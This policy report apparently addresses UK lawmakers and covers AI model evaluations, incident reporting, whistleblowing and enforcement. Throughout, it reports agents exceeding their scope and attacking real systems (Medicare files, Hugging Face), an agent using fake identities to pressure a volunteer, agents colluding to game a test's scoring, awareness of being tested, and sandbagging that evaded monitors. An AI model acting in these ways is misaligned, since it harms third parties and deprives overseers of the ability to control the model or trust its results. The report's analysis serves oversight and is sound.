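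AISI published the results of its pre-release tests of Astra on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2 per cent of the simulated runs, Sol in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's announcement had put the models in the opposite order.

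The researchers ran each of the 100 scenarios five times, for a total of 500 runs, and 146 out of 500 is exactly 29.2 per cent. No whole number of runs out of 500 rounds to 6.3 per cent, so Sol's total number of runs must have been slightly different, probably because some runs were unusable. GPT-5.5 faced a smaller set of scenarios.

Five runs of one scenario are less informative than five separate scenarios, because a model that attacks once is likely to attack again in the same circumstances. If all 500 runs were independent, the interval for Astra would be about 25 to 33 per cent. On the most cautious assumption, that each scenario counts only once, the intervals are 21 to 39 per cent for Astra and 3 to 13 per cent for Sol. These still do not overlap, so this difference is much better established than the one between the two versions of Mythos Preview.

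The researchers designed the scenarios to make this behaviour likely, so Astra would not necessarily do it in 29 per cent of real hacking jobs. However, many runs ran out of budget, so more attacks might have succeeded with a larger one.

The researchers took the ten scenarios in which Astra had behaved worst in early testing and added a sentence to the instructions stating that anything not listed was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Ambiguous instructions therefore probably caused some of the original attacks, and a careful customer could avoid that ambiguity. But Astra still attacked in 8 per cent of runs when the limits were explicit. In the same ten scenarios with the original wording, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. An automatic reply always told it to use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated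 that reply as approval.

OpenAI's figure and AISI's can both be accurate, because they come from different tests. Companies can also train a model on situations that resemble their own tests, and a good score then shows mainly that the training worked for those situations. In its September additions to the card, OpenAI explains which of its tests it built after training. AISI based its scenarios on recent break-ins, and the newer model did worse in them. A monitor could fairly record that OpenAI's own tests supported its claim about scope and AISI's test contradicted it.

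Socket pointed out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent findings of this kind, although the system card described them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when public and company assessments differ. Astra's launch went ahead even though the two assessments differed.

### Comparing the result with a threshold

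OpenAI treats a model as Critical, its highest level of cyber risk, if the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company decided Astra had reached that level. Its evidence included a perfect score on a public test of whether a model can exploit known flaws. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra also found and exploited two other flaws that nobody had reported.

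Other evidence was less clear. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, tried Astra on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model improved on Sol but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none at the top level. AISI's later Zero Energy result is stronger, since Astra broke into a hardened network in every completed run. But the test used one simulated network with no human defenders and one of the usual Windows protections off, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence body, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift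 in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported.

OpenAI could have pointed to the words "many" and "well-protected" and concluded that Astra fell short. To its credit, it chose the stricter reading, but another company with the same wording and results could have chosen the more lenient one.

Uncertainty also gives the company more choice in how it describes a result. Suppose a threshold is a 50 per cent chance of completing The Last Ones. The intervals for 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 completions both extend from well below the threshold to above it. A company could describe either result as "not shown to cross" the threshold, and a critic could describe either as "not shown to be safe".

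Before the test, the regulator should decide whether the company must prove that its model is below the threshold or the regulator must prove that it is above. If the burden is on the company, the top of the interval should have to be below the threshold. The company would then have a good reason to pay for more attempts, which narrow the interval. If the burden is on the regulator, the bottom of the interval should have to be above the threshold, and the company would benefit from a small test. For severe harms, the burden should be on the company, because it has the model and the computers and the most to gain from a release.

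### How a careful test can still mislead

The most ordinary problem is lack of time. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. Evaluators can run many copies at once, but if they find a set-up mistake on the fourth day of a one-week test, they may not have time to start again. AISI has warned that pressure to keep up with quick releases may prevent outside evaluators from doing the checks needed for a confident result.

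Tests also go out of date. Engadget reported that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. OpenAI's model solved it on its first try. A national body therefore needs staff building the next test while others run the current one, and a budget that allows for a test becoming too easy within weeks.

Models increasingly recognise that they are in a test, which can make them seem more or less dangerous than they are. Souly and colleagues think this may have caused some of Astra's attacks, since an attack on simulated people hurts nobody. In later experiments, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 made no attacks. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) suspect this was partly because the model's written reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a safety test. They left Astra out of some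 of these results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the comparison.

The same researchers advise against dismissing bad behaviour because the model had noted that the situation was fake. Models sometimes describe real situations as simulations too, and Mythos 5 had done so while targeting real people. The researchers also found that asking a model about its conduct cannot replace observing it. Mythos 5 often continued an attack in circumstances where, when they asked it directly, it answered that the attack would harm a real person.

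A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of ability. OpenAI found that, when instructed to, Astra could do this without its monitors noticing. The finding is not evidence that Astra does this without instructions, but it makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, and evaluators can't yet reliably rule out deliberate underperformance.

Finally, the model tested may not be the one customers use. The two sets of Mythos Preview results came from different versions with the same name. After the Zero Energy results, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This is a fair point about what an ordinary customer can do, but it is less relevant to a thief who steals the model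 or to OpenAI's own staff, who may use it with fewer restrictions. Every published result should include a version identifier and a list of the safeguards that were on, so that readers can tell which of these situations it covers.

### When the tester creates the danger

The tests that AISI ran in July 2026 put members of the public at risk. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The classifiers were off, and the models had internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

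Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the volunteer in charge to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because individuals were vigilant.

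By these numbers, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). These rates aren't reliable estimates of how often either model would misbehave again, because the runs affected one another. Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left online.

AISI had left the way open, so the agents did not have to break out, and its monitoring was not suited to watching an evaluation as it ran. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, but the security team did not notice unusual data leaving a test system until 28 July. It then contained the incident within about an hour. OpenAI pointed out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, and AISI accepts that this may have contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible by permitted means.

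Poor instructions do not fully explain the incident. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated it in a simulation, they changed the notes Mythos 5 was working from to include a plain order not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

AISI told GitHub, the website where most of this happened, about the agents' activity and helped notify the users they had contacted. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, is adding live monitoring, and checks that tasks can be solved by permitted means. It ran Zero Energy without internet access. The set-up error in that test did no damage, but it shows that mistakes can still happen after a serious incident.

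An Act that gives AISI the right to access models without their safeguards should also make it responsible for containing them. AISI should have to record why any test needs the internet, keep someone on duty at all hours who can stop a run, and tell people quickly if a test affects them. Someone else should investigate when things go wrong. AISI was right to ask METR for an independent review of the July incident, but it chose the reviewer and agreed the scope itself, which MPs would not accept from a developer. The separate regulator that MPs want could investigate instead, if it had a few people who understood the tests.

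### What reaches the public

Which number a report emphasizes affects what people remember. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines in several countries featured that run, although the median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much. An evaluator should lead with the median and give the number of attempts in the same sentence.

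AISI's report on Zero Energy discusses its limitations at length, which is good practice but probably meant it got less attention. A report that a regulator intends to act on should also include the exact claim, the version of the model, the safeguards in force, the budget, every attempt (including abandoned ones), and the rule for deciding whether the model crossed the threshold.

Some details have to stay out of published reports. A full transcript of a successful attack could help the next attacker, and the July transcripts contained information about real people. AISI and Anthropic let a small number of researchers on each side read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. The published findings come from the complete transcripts, so the redactions did not limit what the investigators could find out. Anthropic published its own analysis, and METR is to receive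 the transcripts for its review.

A recent allegation concerns redactions that may have done more damage. On 30 November the committee chair Liam Byrne told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that Anthropic had "recently redacted a lot of the evidence published by an evaluator" about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the transcript Byrne published that day, does not establish whether this is right. Byrne named neither the evaluator nor the document. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene, but he did not address the redactions. Anthropic was not a witness, so the transcript does not include its account. A monitor should therefore record the statement as an unconfirmed allegation by a well-informed MP, not as a finding against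 the company.

Anthropic could have had a good reason for wanting passages removed. If they described how one AI system monitors another, publishing them might help someone defeat the monitor. But they might also have contained the weaknesses that the public most needed to know about. Byrne's committee could find out by asking the evaluator which passages were removed, who requested each removal, and whether any conclusion changed as a result. It could then ask Anthropic to respond to the evaluator's answers and publish the reply.

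Evaluators could avoid most disputes over what to remove from a published report by agreeing the rules before the test begins. The published version should mark every removal and give the reason, such as personal data, security or a trade secret. Someone independent of the company, perhaps at AISI or the regulator, should compare it with the full version and confirm that the conclusions are the same. If the company and the evaluator still disagree about a passage, that person should decide within a fixed number of days, so that the dispute cannot delay the report until after the model's release.

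## Learning of incidents and of concerns inside companies

A test covers one version of a model for a week or two, but developers run AI agents all year, often on models that no outsider has seen. Between tests, a monitor depends on companies, victims and staff to tell it what has gone wrong. No British law specifically requires a developer to report that one of its agents has broken into someone else's system. The EU and California have set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. All three deadlines run from when the company finds out about the incident, and OpenAI took at least six weeks to find out about one of the most serious cases of 2026.

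### The Medicare break-in

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government site connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The site held health statistics, and the model had bypassed its safeguards during training, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. OpenAI learned of the break-in in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

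OpenAI told the government about its agent's actions 84 days after they happened. It found out about them in August, so it took between 44 and 74 days to notice and then between 10 and 40 days to report them. Even if it found out on 1 August, the first delay was slightly more than half of the total, and a strict reporting deadline could have shortened only the second. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, cited the case in Infosecurity Magazine and argued that compulsory reporting will have little effect unless companies also watch their agents as they work.

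### What a reporting duty has to settle

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries to identify seven design choices. These include who sends and receives reports, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and whether the system covers near misses. Existing rules differ considerably on these points.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock | Who receives it |
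|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Awareness that the company's model was involved | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Discovery | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
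| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours | The developer's knowledge of the incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| UK cyber bill | Significant incidents at essential services and their suppliers | 24 hours, with a full report by 72 hours | Awareness | The sector's regulator and the NCSC |

The EU's AI Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that its model was the cause. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and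 file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

California's definition is much narrower. Stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Nobody was hurt as a result of the agent opening some files in Australia, so OpenAI probably had no duty to tell California about it unless the agent had deceived the company in this way. The agent reportedly bypassed safeguards, but a model can do that without deceiving anyone. The European category of a serious cybersecurity breach fits the case better, but it is unclear whether the European Commission would apply it to a break-in in Australia by a model still in training.

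#### How much the starting point matters

The table compares only the deadlines of the three rules. It gives the last day on which OpenAI could have reported the Medicare break-in on time under each rule, assuming that all three had been in force and had covered the break-in.

| Rule | Counting from the event on 18 June | If OpenAI found out on 1 August | If OpenAI found out on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
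| EU Code of Practice, 5 days | 23 June | 6 August | 5 September |
| California, 15 days | 3 July | 16 August | 15 September |
| New York, 72 hours | 21 June | 4 August | 3 September |

OpenAI's report on 10 September would have missed the European and New York deadlines no matter which day in August the company discovered the incident. It would have met California's deadline if OpenAI had discovered the incident on 26 August or later.

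The deadlines that count from the incident had all passed before OpenAI knew about it, so even an honest company in its position would have missed them. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it gives companies little reason to look for incidents, because a company that doesn't read its agents' logs won't discover anything it has to report.

Drafters could keep the reporting deadline that runs from discovery and also require developers to look for incidents. If developers had to review the logs of every agent with internet access within 30 days, OpenAI would have had to check the June run by 18 July and, under a five-day rule, report by 23 July, 49 days before it did. A reviewer might still have missed the break-in, but the regulator could then ask to see the review.

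The law also has to define when a company has discovered an incident. When Governor Hochul signed New York's law, her office described the 72-hour reporting period as running from the company "determining" that an incident had occurred. Under that wording, a company could delay reporting for weeks while its lawyers decide whether an engineer's first-day suspicion was correct. In a British rule, the reporting period should start when anyone working for the company has good reason to suspect an incident, and each report should give the dates of the event, the first suspicion and the confirmation.

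#### Where reports go and what the public learns

If an AI agent opened patient files at an NHS hospital, the hospital would probably have to report the personal data breach to the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The NCSC would want to know about the hacking, and AISI about the model. According to the Society for Computers and Law, MPs heard that reporting arrangements are fragmented. A simpler system would let companies send one report to one address and have officials pass it on.

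Britain will need to share some reports with other countries. The government's October changes to the cyber bill would restrict international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, Telecompaper reported. A British regulator that learned of a case like Medicare could warn Australia, which belongs to the alliance, but might not be able to warn Japan or South Korea.

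California exempts AI incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous, combined figures each year. This keeps useful details from attackers but prevents customers from learning which developer had the incident. A British regulator could publish a short notice within, say, 30 days, naming the developer, the type of organisation affected and the dates. It could withhold the technical details until the affected organisation had fixed the weakness.

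### Near misses

Miller's *Cyber security* describes HelmGuard, a security company that began monitoring its own AI agents. The agents changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in outside software that nobody had approved. One tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but HelmGuard's defences stopped it. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, where few people would have looked.

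Blocked attempts are the most useful near misses to report, since another company may have the same agent and weaker defences. But a duty to report every blocked action would produce far too many reports. If a developer runs 20,000 agent tasks a day and its safeguards block an action in one of every thousand, it would have to file about 7,300 reports a year. A workable rule might require individual reports only when an agent tried to enter someone else's system or when the last remaining safeguard stopped it. Companies could report the rest as quarterly totals, along with the number of tasks they ran, so that a careful company with good monitoring doesn't look worse than a careless one.

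Aviation has a way to make people less afraid to send such reports. In the United States, pilots report near misses to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. AISI could play NASA's role for AI, while reports of actual harm would go to the AI regulator. The protection should not cover a company that knew of a fault and didn't fix it.

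### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI did, although it could not see inside OpenAI's test.

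On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report. Readers could compare it with separate investigations published that day by two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. Locking up the answers as a preventive measure would therefore not have removed the apparent motive.

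No company could produce findings like these within five days, so a first report should be short and provisional. The regulator should be able to order an independent investigation afterwards. METR depended on OpenAI for records of what the agents had done, and a less cooperative company could have withheld them.

The case also suggests that when the NCSC receives a report of an unexplained break-in, it could send the technical traces to the main developers and ask them to search their agents' logs. AISI should search its own agents' logs too, since those agents acted without permission on the live internet that month.

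### The British proposals

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require the organisations it covers to notify the authorities within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and send a full report within 72 hours, even if the harm was only potential (Foot Anstey, *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill*). They would have to notify both their sector's regulator and the NCSC (Travers Smith, *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*). In September the government widened the test for what providers must report by adding to the data they have to consider (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*).

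These rules mostly apply to the possible victims of an AI agent. If the Medicare site had been a British service covered by the bill, and its operator had first heard of the break-in from OpenAI on 10 September, its 24 hours would have run out on 11 September, day 85. An operator that met that deadline would have complied with the law, and OpenAI's delay would not have broken it.

MPs and peers have tried to bring AI into the bill several times. In February 2026, a Commons committee considered an amendment on reporting AI failures, including ones that an organisation had prevented. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* records that Narayan sympathised with the amendment but would not support it, partly because the bill did not single out any other risk factor for reporting. In August, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment, published by UK Parliament, to find out whether the bill's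 definition of a digital service included AI models and agents.

By 12 October Narayan had changed his position and was considering near-miss reporting. He promised to consult the operators who would have to carry out the measures.

The House of Lords has since added a clause on AI agents to the bill, and MPs have debated it. According to Miller, the clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent causes an incident. It does not make near-miss reporting compulsory. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister replied that he might have to write to her. At the start of December, ITPro still described the bill as upcoming.

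Miller objects that nobody can lose oversight they never had. OpenAI could have made this argument about the Medicare break-in, since it apparently was not watching the agent closely enough to notice. Officials would probably reject this strained reading, but Parliament could prevent the dispute by adding "or absence" after "loss".

Smith explains that the bill might reach a developer directly, because the developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre relied on its model. But this route depends on who the developer's customers are, so it would work poorly for an agent that escapes during training, before anyone has bought the model.

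Smith also worries that regulation will delay Britain's access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Such delays are a reason for caution about tests before release, but a weak objection to incident reporting, because a company can launch a model on time and report any incidents later.

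The business committee, which wants developers themselves to have to report incidents, has also asked ministers to include incident reporting in their aims for Britain's G20 presidency and to publish those aims within three months. The committee will compare the cyber bill's protections with evidence on how companies report incidents, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). If the clause stays as Miller describes it, the bill will not close the gap that MPs identified in November.

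### What former employees told MPs

Some failures never cause an incident to report. For example, a manager might cancel a promised test, and the model might still behave well for months. Usually only the company's staff would know. Bullock and Arnold (2025), writing about California, argue that protecting whistleblowers is a light form of regulation that gives governments access to vital information about risks.

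On 13 October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the business committee that they had left over safety concerns. According to the Society for Computers and Law, they questioned the industry's safety culture and described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives that can keep staff quiet. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said the MPs had heard warnings of catastrophic risks.

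These contracts can bind staff even after they leave. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former staff from them. The case is good evidence that the barriers MPs heard about have existed, but it does not show that every developer still uses them.

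Ordinary share schemes can also discourage staff from speaking out, even without a clause about criticism. Suppose an engineer is due to receive shares worth £2 million in equal parts over four years. If she speaks out after the first year and loses her job, she forfeits the remaining £1.5 million. She may also have to wait for the company to arrange a sale of the shares she already owns, because OpenAI and Anthropic staff have not been able to sell freely on a stock exchange.

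The committee put the former employees' evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The companies said they would not release unsafe models, and OpenAI supported mandatory incident reporting, but neither helps an employee who thinks a model is unsafe and cannot risk telling anyone.

The day before, according to Tech.eu, Narayan had told developers to "listen when your scientists warn of serious dangers", but a minister's advice does not give those scientists legal protection.

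### Where British protection stops

British whistleblowers have had legal protection since the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. An employer must not dismiss or mistreat a worker for making a protected disclosure, and a contract term that forbids such a disclosure has no legal effect. For a disclosure to be protected, the worker must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety.

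This covers some AI cases well. An employee in London who reported that an AI agent had broken into a hospital's computers would very probably be disclosing a crime or a danger to health. The protection is weaker in four situations that matter for frontier models.

- **The danger is serious but improbable.** The law covers a future danger only if it is "likely", which an appeal tribunal in 2004 took to mean more probable than not. An employee who thinks a model has a 5 per cent chance of helping someone cause a pandemic may therefore have no protection on this ground.
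- **The company has broken only a voluntary commitment.** Ignoring a published safety framework is not in itself a breach of a legal obligation in Britain. The 1998 Act does count breaches of foreign law, so an employee might be able to rely on California's law, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks. Few employees would know this before they spoke.
- **There is no suitable official to tell.** Workers get strong protection for going to bodies on an official list, but each body is listed for particular subjects, such as data protection for the ICO. None is responsible for the safety of frontier models. Going to the press is possible but has stricter conditions.
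- **The person works abroad or is self-employed.** Staff in California generally cannot use British employment law. Independent contractors in Britain may also fall outside it, even though developers often hire outside experts to test their models.

Witnesses can partly avoid these limits by giving evidence to MPs, because parliamentary privilege stops British courts from holding that evidence against them. However, a company in California may still be able to refuse to let a witness sell shares.

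California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns, but its protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without such a job who finds a problem in another team's work would have to rely on more general laws.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would cover more people. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) compares the bill with good practice and notes that it includes former employees and independent contractors. They would need only a reasonable belief that there is a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, and could report their concern to a regulator, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. AIWI would like the bill to protect even more people.

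British ministers could fix one gap quickly by adding AISI to the official list, which takes only secondary legislation. Parliament would have to do more to cover dangers that are serious but improbable. It could protect anyone who reasonably believes that an AI system poses a substantial risk of severe harm, or that a developer has seriously misled the public about its safety commitments. It should also stop companies from cancelling a person's shares, or blocking their sale, because that person made a protected report.

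A monitor still has to check an employee's report, because employees see only part of what a company does, and some may be mistaken or have a grievance. If only three people knew of the relevant test record, asking the company for it would identify the source. The monitor should instead ask for all of that quarter's records, and should avoid sending the request right after the employee's call.

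## Responding when a commitment is broken

When a developer breaks a safety commitment, AISI can write to the company and, within limits, publish its findings. It cannot order a correction, impose a fine, delay a release or halt a training run. No other British body can do these things just because a company ignored its own safety framework, although the CMA could act if the company's promises had misled consumers. California and the EU have each given companies' promises some legal force, but by early December 2026 neither had penalised a frontier developer for breaking one.

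### From a private letter to a shutdown

| Response | Legal basis in Britain | What the body should have to show | Can AISI use it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private letter | None needed | A reasonable question about a specific promise | Yes |
| Published finding | None needed, but confidentiality terms and defamation law set limits | Evidence it could defend in court | Yes, within those limits |
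| Order to correct | Act of Parliament | A breach is more likely than not | No |
| Fine | Act of Parliament | A breach is more likely than not, and the amount fits it | No |
| Delay to release | Act of Parliament | Reasonable grounds to suspect severe harm; for a long delay, that the harm is more likely than not without it | No |
| Halt to training or service | Act of Parliament | The same as for a delay, and that a milder step would not be enough | No |

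"More likely than not" is the ordinary standard of proof in civil cases, and British regulators use it for most fines. The standards for delays and halts are suggestions, because no British law yet covers them for AI models.

A letter should quote the promise, set out the evidence and ask for an explanation by a fixed date. Some apparent breaches will turn out to be a misplaced document or a misread sentence, and a private letter lets the company show this before anyone accuses it in public. However, the company can ignore the letter. American officials also began with questions after the attack on Hugging Face, but they could follow up with legal demands. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened a formal investigation in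 September and then served a subpoena, as the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued on 16 November, about four months after the attack.

AISI already publishes test results, but publishing a finding that a named company broke a commitment would be a bigger step. The company could sue for defamation if the finding was false and caused it serious financial loss. AISI would have a defence if it could prove the finding true, or show that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. It should send the company a draft, allow perhaps ten working days for corrections, and publish the company's reply. Alternatively, AISI could give its evidence to a parliamentary committee and let MPs judge whether the company broke its commitment. Parliamentary privilege protects the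 committee's reports from defamation claims, and developers might blame AISI less.

A regulator with all six responses wouldn't need to try them in order. A letter is the right response to a late document, but an agent attacking a hospital justifies an immediate halt, even if the company has never received a letter.

### A duty to follow one's own framework

California's SB 53 legally requires large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to comply with its framework, publish a required document or report an incident, or if it makes a prohibited misleading statement. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

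Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A company with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in $1 million in under 18 minutes, so the bad publicity would probably hurt it more than the penalty. The penalty section also doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a court might have to decide whether a company that skipped one required test for three models broke the rule once or three times.

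The first public dispute over this duty began within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI had classed the model as a "high" cyber risk, and at that level the framework required protections against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI replied that it needed those protections only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and it judged that this one could not. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

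OpenAI may sincerely have read its framework that way. But it wrote the rule, interpreted it at release, and relied on indirect tests because it had no definitive measure of long-range autonomy. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. To avoid such disputes, a British Act could require developers to settle unclear wording with the regulator before release, or else follow the stricter reading.

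Congress is considering a similar national law. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to publish a framework and undergo an independent audit every year. The bill would also create an emergency authority and override state law on some of the same subjects, so California's duty might not last.

### Fines under the European code

To fine a company that departs from the Code of Practice, the European Commission has to show that the company intentionally or negligently broke the AI Act. The departure is evidence of that, but a signatory could still argue that it met the Act's requirements in another way. When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, it must take account of the commitments the company made under the Code.

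The maximum fine for the developer of a general-purpose model is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the same ceiling for the Act's rules on labelling AI-generated content. If T is the turnover in euros, the formula is

maximum fine = max(15 million, 0.03 × T)

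| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €400 million | €12 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €30 billion | €900 million | €900 million |

The fixed sum of €15 million equals 3 per cent of turnover for a company with a turnover of €500 million. Below that turnover, the fixed sum applies and takes a larger share of a smaller company's turnover. At €400 million, it is 3.75 per cent.

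Even a €900 million fine may not deter a large developer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would gain €300 million by skipping a month of safety tests and thinks it has a one in four chance of being fined. The fine would have to exceed €300 million ÷ 0.25, or €1.2 billion, to deter it. If better inspection raised the chance to one in two, a fine above €600 million would be enough, which is well below the €900 million ceiling. A regulator therefore needs access to company records as well as the power to impose large fines.

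Large fines also carry political risks. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Researchers and campaigners had urged the Commission to use its AI powers anyway. One of them, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, thought the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

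### Promises as claims to customers

Even where no AI law exists, regulators can use consumer law against a broken safety promise by treating the promise as a claim about a product. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

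On 30 September 2026, a senior FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating AI companies for unfair or deceptive acts (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The agency had not said at that point whether it had found any violation (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). In mid-October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents, safeguards and marketing (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). It does not appear to have brought a case over a frontier developer's safety promise since confirming the investigation.

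The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain a binding order and fine the company for breaking it. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. An AI developer's vague promise could become a detailed legal duty in the same way, though that might take years. The White House Accord, which Trump called "morally" binding, could also acquire some legal force, because a signatory that falsely told customers it had the accord's controls in place would risk a deception case.

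#### California's case against OpenAI

American states have gone further than the FTC. On 14 October eight of them sued OpenAI, mainly over harm to children, and alleged that it had misled users about whether its safety testing was adequate, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. California's suit a month later comes closest to enforcing a promise about frontier safety. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

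Press accounts describe claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but none under SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53's penalty section provides only for modest fines, whereas Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits. A nuisance claim also doesn't depend on the company having made a promise, because it rests on the danger to the public.

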